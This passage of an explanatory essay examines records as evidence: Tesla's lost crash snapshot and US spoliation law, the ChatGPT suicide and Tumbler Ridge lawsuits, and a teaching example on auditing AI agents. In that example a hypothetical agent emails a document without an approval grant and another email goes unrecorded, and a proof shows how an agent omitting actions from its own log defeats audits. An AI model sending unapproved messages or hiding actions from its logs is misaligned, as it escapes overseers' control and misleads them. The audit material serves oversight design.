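| Radar detects the parked SUV, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 feet | Over 3.8 seconds |
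| The car detects a vehicle | About 170 feet | About 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot aborts, with a visual alert | About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| The car detects a pedestrian | About 116 feet | About 1.3 seconds |

The car did not sound a warning about the obstacles or engage its emergency brakes. Tesla argued that the detections came from a "shadow mode", which gathers data for developing future features and cannot brake or steer. Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the crash at that speed with the driver's foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs' own expert, Alan Moore, conceded that he had never conclusively said the emergency brakes should have triggered. The record therefore shows that the car's software detected the obstacles, but not that a reasonably designed car would have stopped.

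### How the data went missing

After a crash, a Tesla's computer compiles the data needed for this kind of reconstruction into a package the company calls a snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what normally happens next. The car stores the snapshot on its Autopilot control unit, compresses it and sends it to Tesla wirelessly. Tesla's system indexes it under the control unit's identification number, unzips it and spreads the files across its servers, with a second identifier for the trip. Tesla can use these files to make an augmented video, which shows what the car was detecting and planning before the crash.

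McGee's car followed this procedure, according to testimony and court documents cited in Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post article, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. The car uploaded the snapshot immediately after the crash, and Tesla's system sent back an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice for Teslas. The data was still on the chip, but new data could overwrite it.

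About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took the Autopilot unit and the car's touchscreen computer to a Tesla service centre, at a meeting one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician copied data from the touchscreen computer onto a thumb drive and told Riso that it was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data that day. Moore testified that switching on the unit was dangerous because doing so starts automatic processes, which can include software updates, on the computer holding the snapshot.

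The plaintiffs asked for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla said it had no car log data beyond what it had already produced. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers, which the Highway Patrol still had.

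Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what data it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas, strongly objected for the same reason as Moore. The two sides eventually agreed to let him work on a forensic copy. In October 2024, he opened the copy in a Starbucks near Miami airport and within minutes found the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. He used the recovered data to make an augmented video, and the plaintiffs' lawyers later played such a video for the jury.

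The confirmation was as important as the snapshot because it showed that Tesla's account of the missing file was wrong. Tesla's own software had written the confirmation, so it was not an independent record. But the police had kept the computer away from Tesla for five years, except during the visit to the service centre.

### Tesla's explanation

Tesla said it had made a reasonable mistake. Its staff searched the index for the car's identifiers, found none, and inferred that no snapshot had arrived. Tesla argued that it had no reason to try the hacker's "unconventional and untested" recovery methods. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He told jurors that Tesla would never have hidden the data, because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

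When a regularly kept record omits something, Rule 803(7) permits the kind of inference Tesla made, but its staff had shown only that the index had no entry for the file. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of cars send a snapshot after a serious crash and that the index loses track of 1% of the snapshots it receives. If a snapshot is missing from the index, it is then about equally likely that the car never sent it and that the index lost track of it. Tesla knew that cars normally send snapshots after a crash, so it had reason to doubt the index.

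The plaintiffs claimed that someone at Tesla had deliberately tried to delete the snapshot from the servers. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Tesla replied in its post-trial motion that the plaintiffs' experts had confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted. Both statements could be true if someone removed the index entry and left the files in place, but this is a guess. Even a deliberate deletion could have been routine maintenance.

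### The law on lost electronic evidence

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to lost electronic evidence only if a party had a duty to preserve it. The duty arises when the party reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be long before anyone sues. In *Schmidt v. Shifflett* (2019), a federal court in New Mexico explained that the party must then suspend routine document deletion and put a "litigation hold" in place.

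Rule 37(e) requires reasonable steps to preserve evidence, so a party that took them is not at fault if the information disappears anyway. The rule also applies only if the information cannot be restored or replaced through further discovery, the process in which each side obtains evidence from the other. If another copy turns up, the rule gives no remedy, however careless the party was.

If the loss has prejudiced the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice, such as making the party that lost the information pay costs or letting its opponent tell the jury about the loss. The harshest sanctions require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then draw an adverse inference, presuming that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, or instruct the jury that it may or must do so. The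 judge may also dismiss the case or enter a default judgment, so that the party loses without a trial on the merits.

Some federal courts used to allow an adverse inference when a party lost evidence through negligence, but a rule in force since 2015 ended that for electronic evidence. Its drafters reasoned that a party that carelessly loses a file could have lost helpful evidence as easily as harmful, so the loss doesn't suggest what was in the file. By contrast, someone who deliberately destroys a file probably expected it to hurt their case.

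Suppose half of a company's files would help it in court and half would hurt it. If it accidentally loses 5% of each, a missing file is equally likely to be helpful or harmful. If it also destroys 20% of the harmful files on purpose, about 25% of the harmful files go missing but only 5% of the helpful ones, so about five in six missing files are harmful. The inference that a missing file was harmful is therefore only as strong as the evidence that someone destroyed files on purpose.

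A party can therefore lose evidence, have to pay legal fees over the loss and still avoid an adverse inference. In *Mkrtchyan v. Sacramento County et al* (2021), a federal magistrate judge in California awarded legal fees over lost video but refused an adverse-inference instruction, leaving the plaintiff free to ask again. European law treats a defendant's failure to disclose evidence differently, as covered below with the EU AI Act.

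Courts do sometimes impose the harshest sanctions for destroying evidence. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a lawsuit between two self-driving companies in which the defendant, AllRide, disclosed that it had left an auto-delete setting on, which destroyed emails across the company. The judge entered default against AllRide and two individual defendants.

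### Applying the rule to Tesla

Tesla probably had a duty to preserve the snapshot within weeks of the crash. Someone had died, Autopilot was in use, and Tesla's lawyer was arranging a meeting with a homicide investigator about two months later. The duty is less likely to have existed when the car marked its own copy for deletion, moments after the collision. If someone at Tesla deleted the central copy in 2020, that would be much harder to excuse than an automatic clean-up on the night of the crash.

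Whether Tesla took reasonable steps is more doubtful. Once Tesla has received a snapshot, its cars routinely mark their copy for deletion, so the company should be especially careful with the copy it holds. Tesla could argue that it never deleted the files and only failed to find them, but a court can make little use of a file that nobody can find, even if it still exists.

The case does not meet the requirement that the information be lost and irreplaceable, because the plaintiffs' experts had recovered the entire snapshot by the time the dispute reached Judge Bloom. A jury therefore had no lost information to make presumptions about. The plaintiffs also needed the data from the police's computer to prove that Tesla had received the file. Without that data, Tesla's claim that the car had never sent the snapshot might have stood, and a court would have had no reason to consider sanctions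 for losing the file.

### What the judge and jury did

Judge Bloom's April 2025 decision on the missing data rested on Rule 37(b), which allows sanctions for disobeying a discovery order. The plaintiffs asked for a default judgment or, failing that, an order treating it as established that Autopilot was defective and unreasonably dangerous. They did not ask for an adverse inference, and the order does not mention one.

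At a hearing in March 2024, Magistrate Judge Torres told Tesla to produce any further call logs and augmented video that existed. The two sides could not agree on a written version of the order, and one of Tesla's defences was that it could not have violated a directive that was only oral. In effect, Tesla was arguing that an order had to be written down to count. Judge Bloom wrote that Torres had "ordered" the production, but she did not rule directly on this argument, and the plaintiffs also relied on two other orders.

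Judge Bloom rejected both of the plaintiffs' requests in her sanctions order. She did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intended to avoid producing the data, and she noted that the burden of proving bad faith serious enough for a default judgment is "exceptionally high". She also found that the delay had not harmed the merits of the plaintiffs' case, because they had all the data three months before trial. But they had lost time and money, which she blamed on Tesla's "negligent failure" to find evidence it already had. She ordered Tesla to pay all their reasonable costs of obtaining and testing the snapshot and the video, including lawyers' and experts' fees. Tesla had already offered to reimburse them and may have paid much of the bill.

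Her finding about intent applies only to this case. In another Florida lawsuit, a state judge ruled in October 2025 that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two discovery orders. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of the requested reports and other documents four days before the sanctions hearing. That ruling concerned different documents and orders, though it makes it easier to suspect Tesla's conduct in *Benavides*.

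The jury in *Benavides* still heard a great deal about the missing data. Most of what is known about this part of the trial comes from Tesla's own post-trial motion. According to Tesla, three witnesses testified only about the data, and the plaintiffs presented this evidence as a reason to award punitive damages. Judge Bloom then ruled it irrelevant to punitive damages, but she refused to give the jury a corrective instruction or declare a mistrial. She let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects.

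The argument invited jurors to draw much the same inference that Rule 37(e) restricts. But as far as the record shows, the judge didn't tell them that they could or must presume anything. In its detailed complaint about the data evidence, Tesla objected that she had refused an instruction in its favour, and didn't mention an adverse-inference instruction against it. Tesla would almost certainly have objected there if she had given one.

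It isn't clear how much the missing data influenced the verdict. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told the press that she thought jurors had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. An anonymous source familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a "significant impact". Neither Cummings nor the source was in the jury room, and both sides stood to gain from this explanation, which gave Tesla a ground for a new trial. The jurors could have reached the same verdict from the 23 strikeouts and the video of the crash alone.

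## Flagged conversations as proof of what a company knew: the ChatGPT lawsuits

Tesla got into trouble over a record it could not find, whereas OpenAI faces two groups of lawsuits over ChatGPT that involve existing records. The plaintiffs argue that the company's software or staff identified a user who was in danger or dangerous, and that OpenAI knew enough to act but didn't.

Much of this evidence comes from classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a message or image is to fall into a category such as self-harm or violence. If the estimate is high enough, the software flags it, and an employee may then read the conversation and recommend what to do. The flag, the employee's reading and the company's decision are separate events, so a plaintiff who proves one has not necessarily proved the next.

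### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software analysed every message and image in real time. By their count, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The parents say OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

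The parents present these figures as what OpenAI's own systems recorded, but the passage doesn't explain how they got them. OpenAI may have stored the scores at the time, or the family's lawyers may have taken the chats from Adam's devices and run them through the Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI offers to outside developers and that the parents name as the source of one score. If the lawyers calculated the scores afterwards, the figures show what OpenAI's software could detect, not that a flag appeared in its systems while Adam was alive. OpenAI's stored scores, if it kept any, would settle the question.

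The parents also allege that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for signs of a crisis, and that this analysis "would have revealed" warning signs in Adam's. This hypothetical claim is about what OpenAI could have known, and it suggests that the parents have no record of anyone running the analysis.

OpenAI's classifier scored the last photograph Adam uploaded at 0% for self-harm. His parents cite this as a failure of the safeguards, since the software had months of context by then. The score is good evidence that the classifier was defective, but it weakens the claim that OpenAI knew what was happening that night. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, a summary of press coverage, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its classifier sometimes underestimates the severity of content.

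The parents also argue that OpenAI knew its product was unsafe in general. On the day they sued, the company wrote in a blog post that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI thus admitted knowing this by August 2025 but did not say when it found out, and the parents leave open whether that was before or after it released GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They also cite tests OpenAI published that month, in which GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time but scored 73.5% in longer conversations. The tests came out four months after Adam died, so dated internal reports would be much better evidence of what OpenAI knew while he was alive.

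OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the court, it said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that he had described risk factors from several years before he first used the chatbot. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that OpenAI also blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, pointing out that the company's terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm.

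The fact that best supports OpenAI also helps the parents. If ChatGPT pointed Adam towards help more than 100 times, it was responding to signs of distress each time. That makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that its product had not detected the danger, even if no employee had heard of him.

Each side says the other has read the transcripts selectively. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint quoted portions of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had filed the transcripts under seal. It added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed.

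A California court has since combined the case with other lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court. That will take a while, and the 377 flags remain an allegation. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026.

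### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed her mother and brother at home and the other victims at the local secondary school, then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' version of what happened in between. An automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". A safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended giving them to law enforcement, but company leaders overruled it and deactivated the account. The user then registered a second one.

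The allegation about the veto is second-hand. The province's lawsuit cites OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post based on The Guardian's reporting. Like Sutskever's memo, the allegation is a lead that investigators can use to decide whom to question and which files to request. British Columbia seems to see it that way too, since the province told the court that the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are the most important evidence, as Capriel (2026) reported in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*.

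OpenAI says it assessed the case and concluded that the conversations did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes that threshold as a "credible and imminent" threat. Altman later apologised to the town for not reporting the account.

In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It can hardly say that it knew nothing of the Tumbler Ridge account, because it reviewed and closed that account and has explained why it made no referral. It can still say that it did not know of a plan to attack the school.

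One question still in dispute is what the reviewers concluded, and an internal record could probably answer it. The plaintiffs say that two employees thought the threat was credible. That wouldn't contradict OpenAI, because a threat can be credible without being imminent, and a leader who overruled the reviewers may have decided that the test's requirement of imminence wasn't met. A note in the reviewers' own words would show whether they had considered how soon an attack might come.

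Who made the decision is also disputed. The plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs. Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was at issue in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Because Kwon's denial is specific, a dated entry naming the person who closed the case could prove him right or wrong. In his reported statement, Kwon did not say who made the decision or whether the reviewers recommended a referral.

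British Columbia says that OpenAI had the user's name, email address, IP addresses and approximate location for both the first account and the second. If the details matched, comparing them could have shown that a banned user had come back, much as OpenAI's directors could have found the test in India by comparing two sets of files. But unless OpenAI made the comparison, the account details support a claim that it should have known, which is weaker than a claim that it knew.

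OpenAI also uses the logs in its own defence. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025. Since ChatGPT's logs should contain every message, the lack of any mention is strong evidence that the user never named the school to the chatbot, but weak evidence that she posed no threat, because someone can plan violence without telling a chatbot where.

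The size of the log is unclear too. The province and the school district said OpenAI wanted to seal more than 29,000 messages. The larger figure may include ChatGPT's replies, or messages from a longer period. Until OpenAI explains the difference, nobody can be sure which messages its lawyers searched for the school.

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits and had asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, in federal court in San Francisco, to dismiss them all. It argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations and that the company had no duty to warn the police. It had also asked her to send the litigation to British Columbia, and she set a hearing on that request for December 17.

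### What a flag proves and what a reviewer's note proves

A stored flag proves that a classifier gave a message a high score at a particular time, but not that the classifier was right or that anyone looked at the result.

A single flag is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds because ChatGPT has so many users, more than 900 million a week according to OpenAI in February 2026. If one in a million of them were planning an attack, a classifier that caught all 900 but wrongly flagged 0.2% of everyone else would also flag about 1.8 million harmless people. The assumed 0.2% error rate is chosen to match the "up to 99.8%" accuracy that the Raines quote from OpenAI's documentation on self-harm. Only about one flagged user in 2,000 would be planning an attack, and nobody could reasonably call the police about everyone flagged.

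Hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag, but the 377 flags are not independent of each other. A student writing a novel about suicide could set off the same false alarm every evening. A novel would be a less likely explanation for the sharp rise over four months that the Raines describe, and a person reading the messages could probably have told the two cases apart quickly.

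A reviewer's note matters more because it shows which employee saw the conversation, when, and what they thought of it. As with an incident report, the federal hearsay rule would not stop the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs from using such a note against OpenAI. *Raine* is in state court, where a separate evidence code applies.

It is harder to say whether a company knows something that only its software has recorded. The Raines treat what the system flagged as something OpenAI knew. OpenAI could reply that nobody can know what is in a log that nobody has read, a problem covered below with Anthropic's tests. But a company that builds a system to detect people in crisis, and then arranges for no one to see the results, has a poor excuse for not knowing. The Raines' case may therefore be stronger as a complaint about the product's design than as a claim that OpenAI knew about Adam.

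A flag or a note doesn't prove that OpenAI had to intervene. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, one plaintiff has invoked the duty to protect third parties that California law places on psychotherapists. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. British Columbia points out that the company's privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but the policy left that decision to OpenAI. If the reviewers did recommend a referral, that shows the company could have considered one, but a judge has to decide whether the law required it.

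The records also can't show that intervening would have worked. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, the province claims that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack. Whether a call would have done so depends on what officers would have found in the summer of 2025 and what the law allowed them to do. The best evidence would come from the police and from the outcomes of OpenAI's earlier referrals, if the company tracked them. In *Raine*, the transcripts may show that more than 100 suggestions to seek help were not enough, but they can't show what would have happened if the software had ended the conversations or alerted Adam Raine's parents.

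### The incentive not to record

If OpenAI had never scanned conversations for violence, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have had no flag, review or alleged recommendation to cite. A cautious lawyer at another AI company might conclude that a company creates more evidence against itself when it checks its users more carefully and writes down what it finds.

The duty to preserve evidence does little to correct this, because a company can't lose a note that nobody wrote.

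The company would probably keep the logs, because it needs them to run the product. It would be easier to stop writing down opinions. Managers could ask reviewers to phone instead of filing a recommendation, or replace a free-text box with a menu of two options, "threshold met" and "threshold not met". The company would keep its flags, but the file would no longer include its most damaging sentence, in which an employee asks for a call to the police.

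Most companies would lose more than they gained from this. Employees remember what they recommended, and some talk to reporters. If a whistleblower says that reviewers wanted to call the police, a company with no notes can respond only with its managers' recollections. OpenAI's defence would be much stronger if it could produce a note from June 2025 explaining why the threat did not seem imminent. Its other arguments, about the 100 suggestions to seek help and the messages that never mentioned the school, also depend on somebody having kept the conversations.

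Keeping no transcripts wouldn't always protect a company either, since the user may have a copy. The Raines found their son's chats by searching his devices. Without its own records, OpenAI would have faced the same quotations and couldn't have supplied the context it says they lack. It might also have faced a negligence claim for not monitoring.

Lawsuits also show juries a skewed sample of a company's decisions. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 flagged accounts in a year and refers 500 of them to the police. If one of the other 9,500 users goes on to kill someone, the plaintiffs will show the jury that user's file, and the decision not to refer it will look terrible. The company's best evidence that its threshold was reasonable is the remaining 9,499 files, which it can use only if it kept them.

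Keeping no records harms safety more than it harms a company's legal position. Engineers need both the score and the photograph to find out why a classifier gave 0% to a photograph it should have flagged. Without notes, nobody can check whether managers overrule reviewers too often. A company that keeps no records for fear of lawsuits would lose its main means of preventing further deaths and the lawsuits that would follow them.

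### Privacy

Privacy is a better reason to keep fewer records. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a stored conversation can end up in court.

OpenAI has relied on privacy as a reason not to share users' conversations. It says it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and it gave the same reason for not reporting the Tumbler Ridge user. After the shooting it gave her logs to the RCMP, but it refused to show them to the provincial government and asked Judge Corley to keep them sealed.

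On December 3, 2026, the judge refused to seal the conversations, allowing only narrow redactions, including of tactical advice about weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and a US statute that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the statute applied to ChatGPT. Neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, and no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. Media reports had already made many of the messages public.

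Her reasoning is persuasive for this user, who is dead and whose conversations are at the centre of the case, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. The 9,499 other people in the example above would not know that a court was considering their conversations, so they could not object. The company would have to object for them, and a judge would struggle to tell whether it was protecting its users or itself.

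A company could reduce the conflict by deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping the flags, the reviewers' decisions and the reasons for them longer, without the messages. Auditors could then count how often managers overruled reviewers without reading private conversations, but they couldn't check whether a particular decision was right. For that they would need the conversation itself and probably the unflagged messages around it, which is where OpenAI says the missing context in *Raine* is.

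## Checking one claim against records: "a person approves every external email"

In the disputes over OpenAI's safety board, the Tesla crash and the ChatGPT lawsuits, people did not start arguing about which records mattered until something had gone wrong. The book chapter *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes deciding which records matter before anyone looks at them. Its example is an imaginary firm whose AI agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails documents to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao made up the firm's records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example illustrates a method but is not evidence of how real agents behave.

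### Turning the statement into an auditable claim

The firm's statement sounds precise, but an auditor would not know where to start. It leaves open which emails count, over what period, what an approval consists of and where to look for proof of one. Under Zhao's definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy, including the version in force
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
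- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, which fixes in advance what evidence leads to what verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of them. The definition adapts a practice of professional auditors, who before accepting some kinds of work ask whether suitable criteria exist for judging a statement and whether they can get the evidence. Many published claims about AI would do badly on such a test. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims by 12 developers of AI models and rated only 21% as directly verifiable from the information released with them.

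Zhao rewrites the firm's statement as follows: every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant, a permission that the firm's authorisation server issues. The grant must list the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.

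Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes one, the authorisation server writes another, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records deliveries. Knowing which system writes each log tells the auditor whom to ask about it and who could have changed it.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Both changes would probably surprise a customer who had read the original, since the body of an email can disclose as much as an attachment. A firm could narrow a promise this way until it is easy to keep, so an auditor should report what the new version omits along with the verdict.

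The decision rule allows three verdicts.

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that the agent took an action covered by the claim and that the action broke the policy. If the breach consists of something absent, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action the claim covers, and each action complied.
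- **Undecidable:** the evidence establishes neither, and the auditor says which record is missing.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, presents a framework that applies similar verdicts to single actions. A claim about every email is harder to support because the auditor also has to know that no email is missing from the records.

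### What each set of records settles

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and an email tool with no limit on recipients. The auditor can tell that the agent was able to email anybody, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. But a configuration contains no emails, so the auditor can't determine whether a person approved every external email sent in March.

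The logs allow the auditor to look at individual emails.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Gateway's log | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Refers to grant g-5531 | Approval for the same recipient and file | Delivery, with matching recipient and file | Met P-7 |
| tx-23 | A click in the chat interface, no grant | Complete, with no grant for this email | Delivery, with matching file | Broke P-7 |
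| tx-31 | No grant and no identifier linking it to other logs | Lost for that hour | Not described in the example | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

For tx-19, the server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11 on March 4, the agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged the delivery a second after that. The gateway computed the attachment's hash independently of the agent. To fake this sequence, someone would have had to falsify all three logs consistently. This is strong evidence for one email, but the auditor cannot decide the claim about March until they have matched every other delivery.

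The agent sent the email tx-23 to a press address on March 6. Its own entry records the send, and the gateway confirms the delivery. The server's log has no grant covering that email, which contradicts the March claim even if every other email complied.

The verdict depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period in which a person could have issued a grant that was still valid when the agent sent the email. P-7 lets people approve batches in advance, so somebody might have approved tx-23's grant days before that afternoon.

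For tx-31, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour when it moved its storage. No surviving record contains a grant, but an auditor would expect to find one in the server's log, and any grant recorded there that hour is lost. By the earlier calculation, an auditor who was 90% sure that somebody had approved tx-31 should therefore still be 90% sure after finding the log gone. The agent didn't mention a grant. That is some evidence against an approval, at least if the agent usually mentions grants, but it is far from proof.

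Zhao still wants the auditor to report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping, separately from the verdict on the email. US courts reason similarly about electronic evidence that a party loses by accident (see the discussion of Rule 37(e) above). The three verdicts don't distinguish accidental loss from deliberate deletion. An auditor who found signs that somebody had deleted that hour of the log on purpose would have good reason to suspect a breach, even though the verdict on tx-31 would still be undecidable.

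Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened, but a firm can settle this in its policy. If P-7 also required the firm to produce the grant whenever an auditor asked, losing the log would break the policy, although the loss still wouldn't show that nobody had approved the email.

The fourth email is missing from a log that nobody appears to have altered. The agent's log is signed, its entries are linked by a hash chain that makes later changes detectable, and it passes verification. But the gateway recorded four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The agent broke P-7 if it sent the email, but the claim doesn't cover emails sent by a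 person.

The fourth email and tx-23 both went out without a grant, but the auditor can attribute tx-23 to the agent only because the agent's own log contains it. If the log had omitted tx-23, the auditor would have had the same evidence as for the fourth email, and the verdict on tx-23 would have improved from a breach to undecidable. The firm would therefore have benefited from a less complete log. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sent each email, which would remove the advantage of omitting one.

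Zhao also recommends that the gateway check for a grant before delivering anything, which would have stopped tx-23. Such checks can be fast. Nian and colleagues report testing a program that inspects each of an agent's actions before it runs. The program blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

### Why a logged click is not an authorisation

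The log records the confirmation of tx-23 only as an account name and a time. The user may well have clicked "confirm" and meant it, but the log doesn't show what was on the screen or whether the agent changed the recipient afterwards. The interface that recorded the click is also part of the system that needed permission. With payments, companies usually avoid this problem by having one person approve and another pay, and by keeping a separate record of the approval.

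Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the body that develops internet standards, that confirmations inside an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Under the draft, a click to confirm must lead to a grant from the authorisation server. For example, the server could send a request to an app on the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses it without giving the agent any credentials. The server then has its own record of the approval. The draft creates no legal duty, and a working group has since adopted it and replaced it with a new version.

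The draft leaves each organisation to write its own policy, and the rule tx-23 broke comes from P-7, which requires a grant. P-7 therefore makes the grant a constitutive record, in the sense introduced earlier.

If the firm's policy had accepted clicks as approval, the missing grant would not have made tx-23 a breach. Somebody could then argue that the firm's original statement was true of tx-23, since a person apparently did approve the email. But the only evidence of approvals would be the agent's own log, and no auditor could confirm from that log that a person had approved every external email.

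An approval also has to cover the details of the action. If someone approves "send email" and the agent picks the recipient, that person hasn't approved who gets the email. The draft's list of what an audit log must contain includes the tool, the action requested, the user and the time but, as Zhao points out, not an email's recipient. A firm could record every item on the list and still be unable to show that it followed P-7. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy depends on a detail missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the log whether an action complied, however many events the log covers.

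### Two histories that leave the same records

Zhao's central proof compares two versions of March. In one, the agent sent two emails, each with a valid grant. In the other, it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both versions.

Any rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict for both versions of March, because the log is the same in each. "Supported" would be wrong for the March with three emails, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the March with two. Zhao calls a rule sound if it never returns either of these verdicts wrongly, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both.

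This is also why a contradiction is much easier to establish than support. To contradict the claim, an auditor needs one email that the agent sent and a complete grant log with no grant for it. Every history that fits those records contains the breach, whatever other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out every history in which the agent sent another email without a grant, and no number of compliant emails is enough to do that.

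Soundness requires an auditor who has matched 999 of 1,000 emails and cannot resolve the last to return "undecidable", the same verdict as an auditor with no records at all. The three verdicts discard information that a buyer or regulator would want, so an auditor should report the numbers as well. Zhao leaves out sampling, which professional auditors use routinely. Sampling is poorly suited to a claim about every email, because if one email in 1,000 broke the policy, a random check of 60 would miss it 94% of the time.

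### Coverage, authorisation and completeness

The proof leads to three conditions that the evidence has to meet before an auditor can support a claim about an agent.

The first is coverage, meaning evidence that would reveal any unrecorded action that broke the policy. An independent record is one way to provide it. If the independent records would look the same after the agent sent one more email without a grant, the auditor can never support the claim. The firm's gateway log provides coverage only if every email must pass through the gateway. An agent with a web browser might log in to a webmail account and send the document from there. The configuration could not show what happened in March, but it is useful here because it can show which routes were open to the agent.

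The second is authorisation tied to the details of the action. If P-7 requires a person to approve the recipient and the file, an independent record has to show that a person approved that recipient and that file. If only the agent's log shows the approval, the argument about two histories applies again, because the log could look the same if nobody had approved anything.

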